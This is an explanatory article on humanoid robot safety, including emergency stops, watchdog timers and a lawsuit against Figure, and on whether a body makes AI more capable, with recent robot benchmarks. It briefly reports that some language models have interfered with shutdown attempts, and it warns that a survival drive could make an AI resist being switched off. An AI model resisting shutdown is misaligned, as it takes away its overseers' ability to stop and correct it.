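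Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow its robot up to a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. The stop button is on the robot's rear, so a person pinned between its front and a wall might be unable to reach it.

Designers can also make the robot pause without anyone pressing a button. Boston Dynamics says Atlas pauses when a person comes within a certain distance and waits for them to pass. *Humanoid robots*, a university lecture (Hoffmann, 2024), lists a related method, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which a safety system checks that a stopped robot stays still. On a fixed arm, the system can treat any movement as a fault, but a humanoid has to make small movements to balance, so its safety system must allow those and still detect dangerous ones.

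Pausing near people also rules out some of the jobs that humanoids are for, such as helping a patient out of bed. The roboticist Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid's main value comes from touching things.

Another method is a watchdog, a simple timer that stops the robot when a regular signal fails to arrive. The signal may come from the robot's own control program or from a remote operator. If the operator's signal is lost, the watchdog triggers the robot's lost-link behaviour. A watchdog can detect a frozen program but not one that keeps sending its signal while doing the wrong thing.

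A similar timer could work in a data centre, stopping a training run unless staff renewed its permission every ten minutes. This would have shortened OpenAI's incident if the timer had worked and staff hadn't renewed permission out of habit. It would also interrupt harmless work whenever staff forgot to renew permission.

The rules for stopping humanoids are incomplete. ISO's standard for self-balancing robots, still a committee draft in June 2026, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes.

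### The dispute at Figure

The best-documented dispute over a humanoid's emergency stop is a lawsuit against Figure by Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety. He sued in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), claiming that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns.

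The law firm DDG reports that Gruendel had given senior managers written recommendations, including keeping a certified emergency stop. The complaint alleges that Figure dropped the certification and that employees stood close to robots without reliable stop controls (Kalil, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). No court had ruled on the claims when these accounts appeared.

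Certification matters because a stop button that looks reliable can still depend on the program it is supposed to override. In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a robot's emergency stop needs to work independently of the AI.

Even a certified stop button wouldn't prevent every injury. Gruendel's complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that hit a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. A robot's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers half a metre in a quarter of a second, while a person may need a second to notice the movement and press the button. Pressing it can prevent a second blow, but preventing the first or making it less harmful would require automatic sensors and limits on speed and force.

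### Batteries and fleets

A robot that can't recharge itself eventually stops, even if nobody can reach it. Figure 03's battery would last about five hours, while data centres in Virginia ran on backup power for several days. The robot may fall if it doesn't sit down before its battery runs out.

Atlas can swap its own batteries, so to limit how long it could run, staff would have to lock the charging area before the robot took another battery. Even then, it might have hours of charge left.

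Remote control makes it easier to send a stop command to a large fleet. Staff can end one job on a server and cut off the AI for every robot that depends on it, which was up to 64 robots in the factory test by Adamopoulos and colleagues. The robots must then stop safely by themselves. If 1,000 self-contained robots had no working radio and one worker took two minutes to reach and stop each one, stopping them all would take more than 33 hours.

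## Does a body make an AI more capable?

A body lets an AI do physical work, but an AI doesn't seem to need one to be intelligent. General language models are now among the best at controlling robots. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the testing company Playground, two of them top the company's robot index, ahead of every model designed for the job. But the language models are still slow and clumsy. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in a simulated test in November, none of nine leading models got any laundry into a washing machine.

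People who favour embodiment make three claims that are easy to confuse: that intelligence requires a body, that a body teaches an AI things it can't learn from text or video, and that a body lets an AI do more kinds of work. A robot company needs only the last claim to be true.

### Does intelligence require a body?

Brooks argued that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators, which is a strong form of the claim that a body makes an AI more capable. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he based this partly on evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, and far less time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that moving and reacting are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already do both.

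Rolf Pfeifer, who directed the University of Zurich's AI laboratory, also appealed to natural history. "There is no algorithmic ether in which brains arise," he said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*. The roboticist Josh Bongard argued in *Manipulators and Manipulanda* (Bongard, 2015) that machines must act in order to think, and must have bodies in order to act. He drew on the hypothesis that people first learn to handle objects and then use that experience to learn subtler skills, such as influencing other people.

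AI developers have since produced these abilities in the opposite order. In July 2025, no robot could reliably tidy a kitchen, but experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, within the usual time limit.

Models have improved since then, including the cheaper ones. In November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it sells for speed and everyday work. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026), Google reports a score of 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, where an AI completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Google's previous fast model scored 18.2%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Hydrogen scored 51 at its default setting and 54 when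 it reasoned for longer. The larger Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that these models learned from text that people with bodies wrote, so their knowledge is still grounded in physical experience. That may be true, but it's a much weaker claim, because it means only that somebody needed a body at some point, not that the AI needs its own.

Evidence from people also counts against the strong claim. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that leaves them barely able to move their limbs, usually develop normal language and reasoning. But they have working senses and people around them, so their case doesn't show that a mind could develop without any contact with the world.

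Bongard's argument may require only some contact with the world. In FARSIGHT's *Embodying Artificial Intelligence*, he says an agent has to "push against the world and have the world push back", or it can't understand cause and effect very well. A software agent gets some of this without a body when it runs a program, receives an error message and tries something else. Andrew Philippides, a professor of biorobotics at the University of Sussex, tells FARSIGHT that a machine can have "situatedness", meaning that it is in an environment and aware of it, without its body being important.

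Brooks was right that moving and handling objects would be hard, but wrong to expect that machines would have to master movement before language. "The language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck," the roboticist Stefanie Tellex said, half-jokingly, in Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*.

### Would a body make an AI more careful?

Bongard also thinks a body would make AI safer. He tells FARSIGHT that AI without one is "unsafe" because it has no "skin in the game". People know they are fragile, and this affects everything they do. He thinks a machine that doesn't realise it may be at risk is dangerous.

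But a robot can break its arm without the AI losing anything, since engineers can load the same model into another robot. The AI will be careful only if its training or instructions make it careful, and developers can train a model to avoid damage whether or not it has a body. Instructions alone may not be enough. Laurente-Ticong reports that in an experiment alongside the laundry test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after researchers told them it was fragile.

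It is useful for a robot to protect its wrist, but a strong concern for its own survival could also make an AI harder to control, because it might resist being switched off. Bongard similarly warned in his 2015 essay that machines commanded to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would teach people the most about how minds can differ, but would probably leave them very little time to learn it.

### What can a body teach?

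The claim about learning is more plausible. *A call for embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) proposes embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence, and contrasts it with the "static learning" of language models, which learn from a fixed collection of data. New Atlas reports that Giulio Sandini, a professor of bioengineering, said that for human-like intelligence "the machine has to be able to acquire its own experiences".

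Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, tried to put numbers on what text leaves out. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

He compared this with roughly 20 trillion bytes of text for a large language model, less than a fiftieth as much. The comparison overstates the difference, because most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. The comparison is also an argument for learning from sight, which a computer in a rack could do by watching video.

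An experiment on kittens gives better evidence that having a body itself helps. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For a few hours a day, they put each pair in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The passengers caught up within about two days of moving around freely. The walkers had learned something by moving that the passengers had not learned from sight alone, but the experiment tested only how the kittens guided their bodies, not whether they could reason.

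Text can convey some physical knowledge. Scientific American reports that Princeton researchers asked the language model GPT-3 to describe 27 tools, then used its answers to help train a simulated robot arm. The arm correctly picked up an unfamiliar crowbar by the long end, while an arm trained without the descriptions reached for the curved end.

Models don't always use such knowledge without a reminder. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻 on tests in the RoboColiseum robot simulator, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to carry it. After the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The hint was one sentence of text, so in this case the model didn't need a body to learn what to do, although the article takes the initial failure as a sign that language models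 lack physical common sense.

Words are less useful for learning how hard to squeeze a wet glass or how it feels when the glass starts to slip. A robot can measure these only by touching objects. A well-designed body can also reduce how much the robot has to know. Cecilia Laschi, who builds soft robots, told New Atlas that the human knee adjusts to uneven ground mechanically, "without using the brain".

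### Why robot data is scarce

Developers could train language models on trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had been recording the forces in robots' fingers. Developers have to collect most of that data themselves, and each robot takes an hour to produce an hour of it.

A large language model may train on ten trillion tokens or more. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 million hours to read them all. A thousand robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 250 years to collect that many hours of experience. These figures give only a sense of scale, because an AI doesn't learn the same amount from an hour of reading as from an hour of movement, and nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs. DROID, a well-known set of robot recordings published in 2024, contains 350 hours and took 50 people a year to collect.

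Simulation is one way around the problem. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and none of them wears out. To train Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), Google DeepMind used Argon to create thousands of simulations from real camera data, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

A robot can also use simulation to rehearse a single job. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon got Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to put drink cans in a pedal bin. Argon first built a virtual copy of the bin and practised balancing the robot on three legs, then had the real Spot step on the pedal.

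What works in a simulation may fail on a real floor, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. FARSIGHT notes that even a bouncing ball is hard to simulate accurately. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface until it tripped on a textured, high-friction carpet, which led the company to buy a lot of carpets.

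Video is a second source of data. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. In Meta's tests, robot arms using the model picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories absent from its training data. This suggests that training on video can replace much of the physical practice. However, ordinary video doesn't record force or touch, so it helps less with jobs like tightening a screw.

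Developers can also reuse what one robot has learned in another. Google DeepMind's newest on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, though that doesn't mean it can learn any new task from so few. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained its model specifically for each task in the launch video, using remote operation by people, video examples and simulation.

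### Gemini Robotics 2

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, combines learning from different sources in three models:

- **Gemini Robotics 2** is the action model, a VLA. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one also controls its legs. On the humanoid Apollo 2, it walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it on a shelf. It can also tie knots with a five-fingered hand.
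- **Gemini Robotics ER 2** is the reasoning model. It talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes, gives the steps to an action model and checks whether each has worked. It can also search the web.
- **Gemini Robotics On-Device 2** is a more efficient VLA that runs on the robot itself.

Parada's July announcement gives no success rates for either action model, so it doesn't show how much ability a robot loses by using the on-device model. The TechCrunch report that Human Progress quotes gives no figure for the gap between the 2025 models either. Gemini Robotics 2.5, the new version from November, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News.

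Hansen and Xu do give measurements for the reasoning model, ER 2. When shown a frame of video and asked which of five stages a task had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which could still be long enough to overfill the cup.

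### How well robots work now

The laundry test came from a benchmark introduced on 25 November in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, while separate software kept the robot balanced. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only its own notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

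The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor belt and walking through a warehouse. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts at each task, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six. Grasping was the main problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot carried it pressed between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

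| Task | Robot and model | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a warehouse without moving packages | Simulated humanoid, nine language models | Full marks for all nine | Artificial Analysis |
| Put dishes in a dishwasher | Simulated humanoid, nine language models | 5 dishes racked in 90 trials | Artificial Analysis |
| Put laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, nine language models | No items loaded | Artificial Analysis |
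| Stand three bottles upright | Physical arms, Astra with improved control software | 10 successes in 10 trials | Robocurve |
| Assemble car parts | Physical Apollo 2 humanoids, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% success, number of trials not given | Google |

In the bottle test, Astra's performance depended heavily on the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong reports that with the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of computing per attempt. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once. With these changes, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of 4 minutes and used about $13 of computing per attempt. With only ten attempts each, a difference in success this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Even with the new controls, Astra took over a minute per bottle.

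The 96% success rate in Mercedes-Benz factories may be good enough for a job where a person can correct occasional mistakes, but it's less impressive for chores with many steps. If a robot had a 96% chance of getting each step right and couldn't correct its errors, it would complete a 20-step chore only 44% of the time. If it noticed every error and could try each step once more, that would rise to 97%, which is why a reasoning model that checks the robot's progress is valuable. A second attempt doesn't help, however, if the first causes damage that can't be undone, such as a broken plate.

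These numbers may soon be out of date. Playground compares robot models by their odds of beating π0. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose less, from 25% to 43%, on five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025.

Playground projects from three months of progress that, if that pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground benefits from interest in the field because it sells robot evaluations. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. Rachman and colleagues report that he expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years, although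 three years ago he would have said "probably not in my lifetime".

### Can a general model run a robot?

General models can already control robots without training on the particular robot, but they rely on software that engineers write for them. In one of Rao's examples, Argon had a robot arm turn a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The software drew a grid with 2 cm squares on the camera image, provided ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place", and worked out how to move the joints. Argon chose the commands and coordinates, looked at a new picture after each turn and corrected itself.

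*Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen can also control a robot arm from a camera view and an instruction in plain language. It scored 58 on an Artificial Analysis test in which a physical arm does eight tabletop tasks, such as pouring a drink and packing blocks into a box. That is close to Argon's score, and Hydrogen has a lower price per token. However, the result is weak evidence about whether a general model can do without robot-specific design, because Google says it built ER 2's specialised skills into Hydrogen.

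OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that led the humanoid test, may be a better example. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* says Astra can specify the exact positions for a robot's gripper, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a robot model. It briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. AI companies rarely publish everything they train on, so Astra may have learned from some robot data too.

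Its lead on RoboDojo also depended on the choice of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with those that need precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. According to Understanding Robots, a couple more tasks requiring precision among the 42 could have put another model on top. Similarly, in the RoboColiseum tests, four general models beat the specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

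Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could well do both the reasoning and the movement. But Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It pauses for seconds at a time while it reasons, and is far too large for a robot's onboard computer. For now, a general model is more useful for planning and producing training data, with a smaller model to carry out the movements.

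### Physical work without a mobile body

An AI can do some kinds of physical work through stationary machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory's machines prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

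Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for 40% less than the previous best. GPT-5 ran this large programme of physical experiments without legs or hands, though people still prepared ingredients and loaded the machines. The experiment covered only one protein, and both companies had products to promote.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on tasks that included using a pipette, a handheld tool for measuring small amounts of liquid. A humanoid that prepared one mixture a minute would need 600 hours to make 36,000. Automated laboratories use fixed machines that can fill many wells at once, so a humanlike body would be a disadvantage for this kind of work. It's more useful where the work can't be brought to a machine, such as in a home with stairs and cupboards built for people.
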